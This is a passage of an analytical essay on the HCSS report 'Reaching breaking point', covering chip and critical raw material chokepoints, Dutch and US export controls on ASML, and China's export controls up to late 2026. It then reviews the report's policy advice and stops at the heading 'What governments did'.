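# "Reaching Breaking Point": Joris Teer and the HCSS report on semiconductors and critical raw materials

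## What is the report, and which chokepoints does it map?

*Reaching breaking point* (2022), by Joris Teer and Mattia Bertolini of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, is a study of the supply chains behind computer chips and the raw materials that go into them. They wrote it under PROGRESS, a research agreement with the Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence. Officials from both ministries took part in a consultation session in July 2022, but the authors alone are responsible for the contents. HCSS published a short version, with 36 pages of main text, in October 2022. The full version, Teer and Bertolini's *Reaching breaking point* (2023), is dated April 2023 and has about 95 pages of main text.

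Research for both versions ended on 1 September 2022, although they include a few later items, such as Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union speech that month. In October 2022 the US government sharply restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China, but even the April 2023 version does not cover these restrictions.

The report's central idea is a "fragile balance". Advanced democracies, meaning the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and several European states, dominate chipmaking. China, Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) dominate the supply of several critical raw materials (CRM), which are materials of great economic importance whose supply is at risk. Each camp can therefore cut off something the other needs. Teer and Bertolini use the term "breaking point" for the moment when friction between states makes them unwilling to supply each other with vital resources.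 In their view, Europe and Russia reached that point in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Europe and China had not. Most of their first chapter maps chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can halt the steps that follow.

### The chip chain

Making a chip takes three steps: design, fabrication, and then assembly, testing and packaging. American firms lead in design, above all Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, followed by Taiwan's MediaTek, Novatek and Realtek. China's HiSilicon is also significant, but it works mostly for its parent company, Huawei. Europe's one notable design firm, Dialog, has about 1% of the market. Design is comparatively cheap to enter, but every designer depends on specialised software, and Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor dominate that market. Teer and Bertolini count all three as American, though Mentor belongs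 to Siemens of Germany.

Fabrication is the hard part of making a chip. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the design up in layers on a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. Cerutti and Nardo (2023) describe the steps for each layer in *Semiconductors in the EU*, a study from the European Commission's research centre. The fab lays a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer, projects the circuit pattern onto that layer through a mask, etches the pattern in and cleans the wafer. The whole process can take 1,400 production steps, and a cutting-edge fab costs around $20 billion. Newcomers also have to catch up with a technology that keeps advancing, because the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years (Moore's law).

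As a result, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the US dominate. The European firms Bosch, Infineon and STMicroelectronics hold niches, for instance in chips for cars. China's main contender, SMIC, is strong in older, "mature" chips, and in 2022 it reportedly made something close to a 7-nanometre chip. (Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced chip.) China's share of world chip sales rose from 3.8% in 2015 to 9% in 2020, but the country consumed about a quarter of the world's chips, so it still had to buy most of its chips abroad.

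The last step, packaging, is the least exclusive. Firms slice the wafer into separate chips, test them, wire them and seal them in a protective case. ASE Group of Taiwan and Amkor of the US are among the leaders, and three Chinese firms, JCET, TFMC and Hua Tian, have become much more competitive. The equipment is relatively inexpensive and the chemicals don't have to be as pure. A country that lost access to a packaging plant could presumably replace it far sooner than a fab.

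Taiwan matters so much because TSMC makes the chips that other companies design. Nvidia and Qualcomm lead the world in chip design but own no fabs, so they rely on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. According to Cerutti and Nardo, Taiwan makes 92% of the world's logic chips (such as processors) below 10 nanometres. Natural events can disrupt supply, as a severe drought did in 2021 when it contributed to the global chip shortage. But HCSS worries most about war, and the experts it surveyed put the odds of a Chinese blockade or invasion by 2032 above 50%.

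Cerutti and Nardo warn that their figures go by the location of a company's headquarters and that a count by factory could look dramatically different. SK Hynix of South Korea makes nearly half of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in the Chinese city of Wuxi, and Samsung makes about 40% of its flash memory in Xian. Teer and Bertolini also sort firms by home country. This makes the democracies' control of the chain look stronger than it is, because Beijing could shut the production lines that make a good share of "South Korean" memory.

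### ASML and the other Dutch firms

The report includes the Netherlands mostly because of ASML, which builds lithography machines that use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2022 ASML had more than 80% of the DUV market, where it competes with Canon and Nikon of Japan, and 100% of the EUV market. It was also the only firm developing High-NA machines, the next generation of EUV.

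Teer and Bertolini call ASML an "irreplaceable node" because they think a rival could need decades to catch up. One EUV machine can cost over $200 million, and shipping it takes several jumbo jets. ASML owns the key technology and has deals, many of them exclusive, with up to 800 suppliers. These suppliers make ASML hard to copy, but they also make it dependent on parts from places such as the US and Taiwan, even though final assembly happens in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. Partly for this reason, the Dutch government has less control over ASML than one might expect from the company's 100% market share.

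Independent figures support the claim about lithography. According to Cerutti and Nardo, EU firms made 91% of world sales of optical exposure tools, the category that covers these machines, in 2021, and Japanese firms made most of the rest. Across all chipmaking equipment, though, the EU had only 19% of sales, against 42% for North America and 29% for Japan. Japanese firms sold 94% of the equipment that handles the light-sensitive coating, and North American firms sold 93% of the ion implanters, which embed atoms in the wafer. Several firms may divide these national or regional shares, whereas ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Still, a fab needs all of these machines, so the United States and Japan also hold chokepoints, and Europe is exposed to them.

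Two smaller Dutch firms, NXP and ASM International, give the Dutch government far less leverage than ASML does. NXP designs, makes and packages chips, chiefly for the car industry, but relies on other companies, including TSMC, for part of the fabrication. ASM International supplies fabs with machines that deposit very thin layers of material on wafers, but it has competitors, and most of its operations are outside the Netherlands.

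### The materials chain

Chipmakers buy refined chemicals and metals, mostly from Japanese and European suppliers. Teer and Bertolini trace these materials back through three stages. A mine extracts the ore, and a refinery, often close to the mine, separates out the metal. A processing plant then converts the metal into the product industry needs, such as cobalt sulphate.

Some stages take much longer to rebuild elsewhere than others. A new mine takes seven to fifteen years to go from exploration to production, and the International Energy Agency estimates that it can take twenty. A refinery takes several years. A processing plant takes one to two years to build, but customers may then need up to 18 months to approve its output. Pollution, local opposition and the loss of know-how add to the delay in Europe, where mining and refining have been declining for decades.

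The table lists the six materials as Teer and Bertolini describe them. World shares are for 2020, and the last column gives their figures for where the EU buys directly.

| Material | Role in chipmaking | Main producers, 2020 | Direct EU reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palladium | Helps the metal layers in a chip stick together | Russia 43%, South Africa 34%, Canada 9% | Unknown; the EU assumes about 40% from Russia |
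| Cobalt | Improves the copper circuits in the newest chips | DRC 69%, Russia 6%, Australia 4% | 68% from the DRC |
| Gallium | Base for chips that switch fast and withstand high voltages | China 97%, Russia 2% | Just over a quarter from China |
| Germanium | Alloyed with silicon in high-speed devices | China 68%, Russia 4% | 17% from China |
| Rare earths (17 metals) | Various uses in fabrication | China 58%, US 16%, Burma 13% | 98–99% from China |
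| Silicon | Material of the wafer itself | China 69%, Russia 7%, Brazil 5% | No known chip-grade supply from China |

In 2020 Chinese companies owned or had a stake in 15 of the DRC's 19 cobalt mines, and most of the metal went to China for refining. The entry for rare earths is the vaguest. Teer and Bertolini do not specify in this chapter what each of the seventeen metals does in a fab, and they focus more on China's record of using rare earths as a weapon, notably against Japan in 2010.

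### How well the map fits

Silicon is an awkward fit for a table titled "Stranglehold". China produces 69% of the world's silicon, but chips need extremely pure polysilicon. Cerutti and Nardo give the minimum purity as 99.9999% for solar cells and 99.9999999% for integrated circuits. Teer and Bertolini themselves report that Chinese polysilicon does not reach chip grade and that, as far as anyone knows, the chip industry does not use it. Five manufacturers from Germany, the US, Japan and Norway supply nearly all chip-grade polysilicon, with Wacker Chemie and Hemlock at about three quarters. The source for this is the US Semiconductor Industry Association, in comments to the American government on a law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The association had an interest in reporting a clean supply chain, but the purity figures do not contradict its account.

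Teer and Bertolini include silicon for two reasons. Solar panels depend on Chinese silicon, and a shock in the bulk market can spread, as in 2021, when power cuts in China sent the price up 300% in two months. These are fair reasons to worry about the energy transition, but they don't show that China has leverage over chipmaking. Teer and Bertolini partly concede this when they call silicon "the odd one out", and at one point they say there are five materials and then list six.

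Another difficulty is that the report labels its column of world shares "production (mining)", although nobody mines gallium on its own. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual minerals review, explains that producers recover it mostly while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and otherwise from zinc residues. China's strength therefore comes from its refineries, not its geology. *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that China has less than half of Brazil's bauxite reserves and less than a fifth of Australia's. The pattern extends beyond gallium. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) contrasts China's share of gallium production, up to 98%, with shares of mineral reserves that range from 20% to 52%.

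If the bottleneck for gallium is a recovery unit at an alumina refinery, adding supply would probably take a few years, rather than the seven to twenty needed for a new mine. Price would then be the bigger obstacle, because a plant outside China would have to compete with Chinese producers that have spare capacity.

Cobalt is another by-product. IISD (2026), a research institute on sustainable development, attributes 78% of cobalt production to copper mining, 22% to nickel mining and about 1% to mines that target cobalt itself (the figures are rounded). The supply of cobalt thus depends heavily on demand for copper, and a higher cobalt price alone will not quickly lead to new mines. Teer and Bertolini write that the DRC is one of the few places where miners can extract cobalt on its own. Perhaps some can, but such mining cannot account for much of the country's output.

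For rare earths, by contrast, the 58% in the table understates China's position. CSIS, citing the International Energy Agency, puts China's share at about 60% of mining and about 90% of processing and refining. A mine in California or Australia does little to reduce a European buyer's dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there.

### World output and European dependence

A country's share of world output can also differ from its share of EU imports. China made 97% of the world's gallium in 2020, but the EU bought only a little over a quarter of its gallium from China. Teer and Bertolini argue that the lower figure is misleading because it leaves out gallium that reaches Europe inside finished products. Cerutti and Nardo add that Germany supplies 35% of the gallium the EU uses by refining raw gallium from China, so an interruption in China would also stop the supply that is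 counted as German.

The same thing happens with other materials. Only 11% of the EU's platinum imports come directly from Russia, but the share rises to 33% when Cerutti and Nardo include Russian platinum that arrives through third countries. For phosphorus from Kazakhstan, the share rises from 30% to 60%. Such numbers can be rough. For germanium, Teer and Bertolini put the EU's reliance on China at 17%. Cerutti and Nardo write in their text that half of the EU's imported germanium comes from China, but their table gives 32%, for a customs category that combines germanium oxides with zirconium dioxide.

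So Europe's true exposure lies between the direct import share and the share of world output, and for gallium it is probably much closer to the share of world output. A good part of that exposure comes through chips. Cerutti and Nardo find that the EU depends on imports for about 64% of its chips but only 29% of the raw materials in their small sample. If a Taiwanese fab ran out of gallium, European carmakers would be affected even if they had imported none of the metal themselves. Teer and Bertolini also make this point, and it is a good reason for them to track threats to Taiwan's supplies as well as Europe's.

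### Where the shares stand now

Teer and Bertolini took their 2020 shares from the US Geological Survey (USGS), so the agency's February 2026 review allows a fairly direct comparison. China has become more dominant in gallium. Schnebele estimates that it produced 900,000 kilograms in 2025, or 99% of the world total, up from 317,000 kilograms in 2020. The market remains tiny. American firms imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025 and consumed 19,000 kilograms. Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine still have idle plants that could together make an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year, about five times US consumption. This fits the view that production stays in China more because of cost than because of any physical limit.

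The DRC's share of mined cobalt has also risen, from 69% to 73%, according to Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026). Indonesia, which is not among the four leading producers in the HCSS table, is now second with 14%, and Russia's share has fallen from 6% to about 2.5%. China is still the largest refiner.

There is no official update to the 68% estimate of China's share of germanium production in 2020. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, names China as the leading producer but gives no country shares, because most producers do not report their output and the available estimates are hard to verify. That makes the 2020 figure somewhat doubtful too, although CSIS gives a similar one, roughly 65%. Chips are also a minor use of germanium. In the US, fibre optics and infrared optics each use more of it than semiconductors and solar cells do.

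IPA (2026), the industry association for platinum-group metals, puts palladium mine production in 2025 at about 197 tonnes and still lists Russia as the largest producer, ahead of South Africa. Five countries account for about 93% of production. Russia's share of US palladium imports has been slightly lower than its share of world production. USGS's *Platinum-Group Metals* (2026) puts Russia's share of those imports at 36% for 2021 to 2024 and South Africa's at 37%.

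### Does a large share make a chokepoint?

From these figures, which all measure concentration, Teer and Bertolini conclude bluntly, "No critical raw materials = no semiconductors". CSIS proposes a different test, "disruption potential", based on both how concentrated supply is in China and whether buyers could find substitutes or other suppliers. Neon shows why the second factor matters. Russia and Ukraine supplied up to half of this gas, which chipmakers use in lithography lasers, and the war cut off most of that supply. Chipmakers drew on their reserves and learned to use less, and a year later the price was almost back to normal.

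Gallium does badly on both counts. CSIS rates its disruption potential as high, and germanium's as "moderate to high". Silicon carbide can replace gallium in some power chips, but Schnebele reports that many military uses have no effective substitute. This evidence supports the HCSS map for the two metals where China's position is best known, though the danger is mainly to specialised chips for radar, telecommunications and similar uses rather than to chipmaking as a whole.

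The test also covers materials that the HCSS list leaves out, including fluorine, arsenic and copper. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, and China supplies about 63% of fluorspar, the mineral it comes from. Teer and Bertolini present their six materials as illustrations, not a full inventory, so the omission isn't an error, but hydrogen fluoride does complicate their picture of two camps. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of the chemical to South Korea in a dispute over wartime forced labour, even though both countries belong to the group of democracies that is supposed to hold the chip chain together. South Korean firms coped by producing more at home and finding other suppliers, but ended up more dependent on China.

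## Which of the threats have materialised since 2022?

Teer and Bertolini list ten threats to the supply of raw materials, ranging from a Chinese embargo to a shortage caused by rising demand, and HCSS surveyed experts on how likely such disruptions were within five and ten years. In their third chapter, they argue that Western limits on chip technology give China and Russia "greater incentive to weaponise CRM dependence". Each restriction would therefore make Beijing more tempted to retaliate, though it might not do so every time. Until September 2022 China had issued threats but kept supplying critical raw materials. In January 2020 its ambassador in The Hague warned that trade relations could suffer if the Netherlands kept blocking ASML's exports, and in July 2022 a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "technological terrorism".

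### The restrictions on ASML

From 2018 the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. ASML held a general export licence that covered them, but it expired unused in the summer of 2019 and the government did not renew it. Henne Schuwer, then the Dutch ambassador in Washington, told Teer and Bertolini that, as far as he knew, neither the Netherlands nor ASML received anything in return.

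By 2022 Washington also wanted limits on the older DUV machines. China already had an estimated 700 to 800 of them, which need maintenance support from ASML. The Dutch government had not agreed to limits when HCSS finished its research, but it later did so in stages. Since 1 September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing a film of water between lens and wafer. The government extended the requirement to two older immersion models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

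The September 2024 step tightened controls less than it appears to, because the Dutch government was mostly taking back a decision that Washington had been making. The US claims authority over foreign products that contain enough American parts, and in 2022 the usual threshold for China was 25% of a product's value. ASML's EUV machines fell below it. In October 2023 Washington cut the threshold to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, so ASML needed American permission to ship them. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing the same models itself.

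The current dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026), it would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and give allies 150 days to align their rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The ban on support may matter most, since it would affect machines Chinese fabs already use.

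ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, as Zhang reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the US bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, though the argument isn't foolish. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

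### China's controls on materials

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first DUV rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, and shipments resumed after the commerce ministry began granting licences. The rule covered exports to all countries, including those in Europe.

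China then imposed an outright ban, only on exports to the United States, on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory. The Chinese notice forbids exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also bars, "in principle", sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to any American buyer.

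In April 2025 China turned to rare earths and began to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and some European makers of car parts stopped production lines. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths. As Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains, Beijing also claimed authority for the first time over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The US had long controlled chips in the same way.

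China has suspended some of these restrictions. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October 2025, it paused the October rare-earth controls and the general ban on gallium and germanium sales to the US, each for about a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the rare-earth suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. The ban on sales to the US would have returned on 28 November, but Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that its suspension was extended to 27 January.

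China never suspended its other measures. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on supplying American military users remains in place. Exporters also still need licences for gallium, germanium and the first seven rare earths.

China's restrictions have mostly fallen short of the embargo that HCSS listed. European buyers faced export licensing with long delays, and only the US faced a general ban, which lasted less than a year. American firms could import some gallium metal even during the ban. China did not embargo cobalt, which HCSS included in the same threat. The best-documented damage was to carmakers that ran short of magnets, not to chip factories.

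### The other threats

The table gives the outcome for all ten threats. The survey's five-year horizon ends in 2027 and its ten-year horizon in 2032, so "did not occur" means "has not occurred so far".

| Threat in the HCSS list | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russian embargo on palladium | Did not occur |
| Chinese embargo on gallium, germanium, cobalt and rare earths | Another form: licensing for all buyers, and a temporary ban for the US |
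| Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Did not occur |
| Naval war in the East China Sea | Did not occur |
| Naval war in the South China Sea | Did not occur |
| US blockade that halts China's oil and gas imports | Another form: a US blockade of Iran |
| Instability or civil war in the DRC or along transport routes | Another form: government limits on cobalt exports |
| Stricter EU and US rules on responsible sourcing | Occurred for solar silicon, with little effect on chips |
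| Shortage caused by rising demand | Did not occur |
| Lockdowns or stoppages in China | Did not recur on that scale after lockdowns ended in December 2022 |

Russia kept exporting palladium despite having a strong motive to stop. From 2022 the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all banned chip sales to Russia, which retaliated by cutting gas deliveries to Europe to a quarter of their 2019 level and freezing neon exports. When the EU closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, traders flew palladium through Doha or Istanbul, and the price passed $3,000 an ounce in March 2022. By 2024 it had fallen below $1,000. Russia remained one of the largest suppliers, even to the US.

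Palladium is used mainly in the exhaust systems of petrol cars, and electric cars have no exhaust. An exporter that withholds a metal from a weakening market mostly loses revenue, and this is probably a large part of the explanation.

**Cobalt.** The DRC did have a war, but it did not stop the cobalt mines. The Rwandan-backed M23 rebels took the eastern cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, about a thousand kilometres from the mines in the south-east. In February 2025 the government suspended all cobalt exports to raise a very low price, and in October it replaced the suspension with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. The price more than doubled during 2025, from about $21,000 a tonne. The experts were right to expect trouble with Congolese cobalt, but it came from the government's desire for a higher price, a motive the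 HCSS list does not include.

Chinese forces have held several large exercises around Taiwan, but China has neither blockaded nor invaded it. This doesn't contradict the experts, who put the odds below 50% for the first five years and above 50% only for the full ten years.

HCSS imagined that the US might cut off China's energy imports in the Strait of Malacca or the Strait of Hormuz. A war between the US and Iran that began in February 2026 disrupted shipping through Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The strait reopened around the start of July after more than 100 days, according to Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens* (2026). But Trump reimposed a naval blockade of all Iranian ports in mid-July, according to Tan's *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade* (2026). In late August, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still refusing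 to reopen the strait unless Washington accepted their conditions, according to Ehab and Choukeir's *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say* (2026).

The target was Iran, not China, but China's imports of Iranian oil nearly halved, according to Gnana (2026), in *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*. Beijing does not seem to have responded by withholding materials, and in November it extended both of its suspensions. Chipmakers are more directly exposed through helium, which fabs use for cooling. Qatar, one of the largest producers, ships it through the strait. Helium is not among the six materials HCSS studied.

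**Rising demand.** The experts thought a shortage caused by the energy transition was the most likely threat. Demand for chips has grown, and an expert whom Zhang quotes attributes ASML's strong orders to AI. Supplies of the materials have mostly kept up. World gallium production almost tripled between 2020 and 2025, makers of solar-grade silicon had far too much capacity in 2024 and 2025, and the DRC restricted cobalt because the market had a surplus. Where buyers ran short, as with magnets, a government had usually intervened. The prediction could still come true by 2032, since a new mine can take more than a decade to open, but for now the evidence points the other way.

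**Sourcing rules.** An American law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang has held up imports of solar panels since 2022. It has barely affected chips, because the chip industry does not appear to use Chinese polysilicon. The EU has postponed its main law on companies' supply chains.

### Nexperia: a disruption outside the map

The clearest shock to Europe's chip supply since 2022 came from a dispute over control of Nexperia, and involved none of the six materials. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that used to be part of NXP and now belongs to Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, as Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia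 Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, because he feared that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Within weeks carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began exempting civilian shipments in November, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November.

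The United States had put Wingtech on its export-control blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, one day before the Dutch order, it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

Nexperia has yet to recover. Its Dutch headquarters and Chinese operations have operated separately for more than a year, and the Chinese side has looked for wafers elsewhere. In November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). The court has since placed new restrictions on Wingtech. Nexperia's interim chief executive thinks the two halves could still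 reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

This case fits poorly with the HCSS map, which places China's strength in raw materials and the democracies' strength in chips. China stopped European chips at the packaging stage, the part of the chain that is easiest to enter. A rival packaging plant may be quick to build compared with a fab, but a carmaker with a few weeks of stock can't wait even that long, and it also has to test and approve any replacement part.

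Teer and Bertolini noted China's growing strength in packaging and older chips, and its purchases of Western chip companies. One of their footnotes cites Nexperia's takeover of Britain's largest chip plant. They did not combine these points into a threat, because all ten of their threats concern materials.

### Did Western controls cause the Chinese ones?

The timing of China's export controls supports the HCSS claim. China announced its gallium and germanium licensing three days after the Dutch DUV rules, its ban on sales to the US one day after new American chip controls, and its October 2025 rare-earth rules ten days after Washington widened its blacklist. Such measures take time to draft, so Beijing presumably had them ready and chose when to announce them, but they were still at least partly a response to the Western restrictions.

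But China's restrictions had other triggers besides chip controls. China introduced its April 2025 rare earth licensing two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and the licensing harmed European industry more than the gallium rules did. China had also restricted rare earths in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a maritime incident, long before anyone limited ASML's exports. Teer and Bertolini connect China's record of economic coercion with what Beijing calls its "core interests", mostly territory and sovereignty. China would probably have used rare earths in the 2025 trade war even without chip controls.

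Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, instead told Global Times that the controls serve national security and help prevent international instability. This fits the ban on military users, which Beijing has kept throughout, since gallium is used in military radar, but it fits the general ban on American buyers much less well. Beijing lifts that ban for two months at a time, in step with trade talks, so it is using the ban at least partly as a bargaining chip. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America story, also cites analysts who say the latest extension roughly matches the timing of the US-China truce.

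The Dutch experience counts more strongly against the claim. The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019 and restricted DUV machines since 2023, yet China has never singled it out for an embargo on materials. Dutch buyers faced the same licensing as everyone else, and China acted directly against a Dutch company only after the Dutch government intervened in a Chinese-owned firm. China has probably held back partly because it still buys ASML's DUV machines and needs ASML's engineers to keep the installed ones running. If the MATCH Act ended both the sales and the servicing, Beijing would have less to lose by retaliating against the Netherlands.

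## What did it advise the Netherlands and the EU, and how was it received?

A new mine can take a decade or more to open, but the experts HCSS surveyed expected serious disruptions within five to ten years. Because of this delay, Teer and Bertolini propose in their fourth chapter that the democracies protect and extend their lead in chipmaking in the short term, so that China and Russia have something to lose if they withhold materials. In the medium term, they propose that the democracies find those materials elsewhere.

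The strategy has no fixed timetable, but "Reaching Breaking Point" estimates that a chip supply chain without China and Russia may be achievable in 10 to 15 years if the EU works with partners such as the US, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India. It describes a purely European chain as impossible for the foreseeable future.

### The five themes

The first of the chapter's five themes, security of supply, draws on Europe's experience with Russian gas. European governments did little about their dependence after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in March 2022 the Dutch trade minister went to Qatar to buy liquefied gas at peak prices. ASML had acted sooner and cut its reliance on Ukrainian neon to about a fifth of the previous level.

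Teer and Bertolini want the government to plan more like ASML and to assume in its raw materials strategy that severe shortages will occur. Officials should help companies trace their supplies back to the mine and run confidential stress tests of events such as a Chinese embargo or a blockade of Taiwan, with ASML, NXP and ASM International taking part. A National Security Council and an Energy Council would check whether energy policies could survive such shocks. They also want politicians to tell voters that thirty years of low inflation and cheap goods were an exception.

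"Reaching Breaking Point" advises accepting the rivalry between the US and China and bargaining harder. The Dutch have little room to refuse Washington, because ASML depends on American factories and customers and Europe depends on American troops. But since the Netherlands apparently got nothing for withholding EUV machines, it should ask for more next time. The report suggests coordinating with ASML over its order book, which held orders for hundreds of machines from companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Presumably the government would try to influence who gets machines first, though ASML depends on its customers' trust and so has good reason to resist. The report also suggests moving export licensing from The Hague to the EU, which might give it more influence.

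Most of the concrete proposals fall under the third theme, cooperation with other countries, though those for chips are domestic. The Eindhoven region, where ASML is based, had 70,000 vacancies in engineering and related fields, so "Reaching Breaking Point" recommends building houses there, easing visas for engineers from countries such as India and keeping a tax break for skilled migrants. It also calls for better protection against espionage, and subsidies closer to those of the US, Japan and South Korea.

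Teer and Bertolini take Japan as their model for raw materials. After China restricted rare earths in 2010, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from over 90% to 58% within a decade. A state-backed company, JOGMEC, invested in mining projects abroad, and Japan also promoted recycling, stockpiling and substitutes. Teer and Bertolini want a similar company for Europe and a refining hub in the port of Rotterdam. They oppose a moratorium on deep-sea mining that binds only the EU. But even Japan still bought most of its rare earths from China after ten years. After Japan's prime minister said that its forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan, China halted exports of certain materials to Japan altogether in early 2026, as Teer (2026) reports in *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*.

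The fourth theme is Europe's leverage over friendly countries. "Reaching Breaking Point" warned in 2022 that a "Trump-like" president might return in 2024, and that a supply chain run by the US, Canada or Australia could also expose Europe to pressure. It therefore advised Europe to invest early in mining and refining in those countries, above all Canada and Australia. It also advised Europe to enlarge its own share of chipmaking, build on its strengths in car chips and lithography, and keep pressing TSMC to open a European fab.

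The last theme is that materials are only one of many dependencies. Even with secure supplies of all six materials, the world would still rely on China to assemble more than half a million iPhones a day.

### The costs

Teer and Bertolini concede that relocation is expensive. The present division of labour keeps chips cheap and speeds up innovation, and Western countries let mining and refining move to China partly to avoid the pollution. Bringing these industries back would raise European emissions in the short term, and new fabs need a lot of electricity. Teer and Bertolini reply that Europe's purchases already cause this pollution elsewhere. That is a fair point about the climate, but it doesn't help people who live next to a new refinery. "Reaching Breaking Point" recommends compensating them early and generously.

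"Reaching Breaking Point" also accepts "limited compromises" on human rights in dealings with suppliers such as the DRC, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. It argues that strict European sourcing rules push out European companies and leave the mines to Chinese ones. A European cobalt refinery might give Europe some influence over conditions in the DRC, because the country would gain another large customer.

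The chapter doesn't estimate what these measures would cost, so they are hard to compare. Stockpiling looks like the best value for a metal with as small a market as gallium. Teer and Bertolini suggest that chip companies consider stockpiling and recycling first, because they use small quantities. But companies have to build a stockpile before the supplier restricts exports. This advice was most useful in the months before August 2023, because China has since kept its exports low enough to hinder stockpiling, according to Teer.

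### Deterrence and provocation

The short-term strategy depends on deterrence. Teer and Bertolini want the democracies to agree privately on which pressure points they would use against China, and to warn Beijing, also privately, of the consequences of an embargo or an attack on Taiwan. They suggest studying a "NATO for Trade", whose members would respond together if China embargoed one of them. They also want to strengthen the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows countermeasures, such as tariffs, against a country that uses economic pressure.

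Yet in the same chapter, "Reaching Breaking Point" repeats the warning that chip restrictions give China a reason to withhold materials. It never addresses this tension directly, but its proposals imply that holding restrictions in reserve deters China, while imposing them provokes it. This is why it refers to keeping the fragile balance intact. It also supports continuing to sell finished chips to China, as long as this does not help its armed forces. The sales pay for research and presumably also give China something to lose.

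The distinction makes sense, but it requires restraint from a government that Europe does not control. A threat works only if China can avoid the punishment by behaving well. The Netherlands was already withholding EUV machines while China was still supplying materials normally, so nobody can now use withholding them as a threat.

The leverage is also shrinking. Teer and Bertolini write that China is catching up in chips much faster than the democracies are expanding their production of materials. If so, Europe may have lost much of its protection before the 10 to 15 years are over. They also concede that countries such as South Korea and Germany may be less willing to punish China than they were to punish Russia, because they depend more on China.

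The report's own precedent is discouraging. In December 2021 the European Council warned Russia of "massive consequences" if it attacked Ukraine, and Russia invaded two months later. The authors might reply that the warning was too vague, or that China has more to lose from a break in trade than Russia did.

Events in 2025 went against the strategy, because China's hold on materials restrained the United States more than Western chip technology restrained China. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) recounts that after China cut its mineral exports, President Trump lowered tariffs, let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China again and postponed extending the export blacklist to subsidiaries. China's restraint towards the Netherlands, however, fits the advice to keep trading.

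### What governments did

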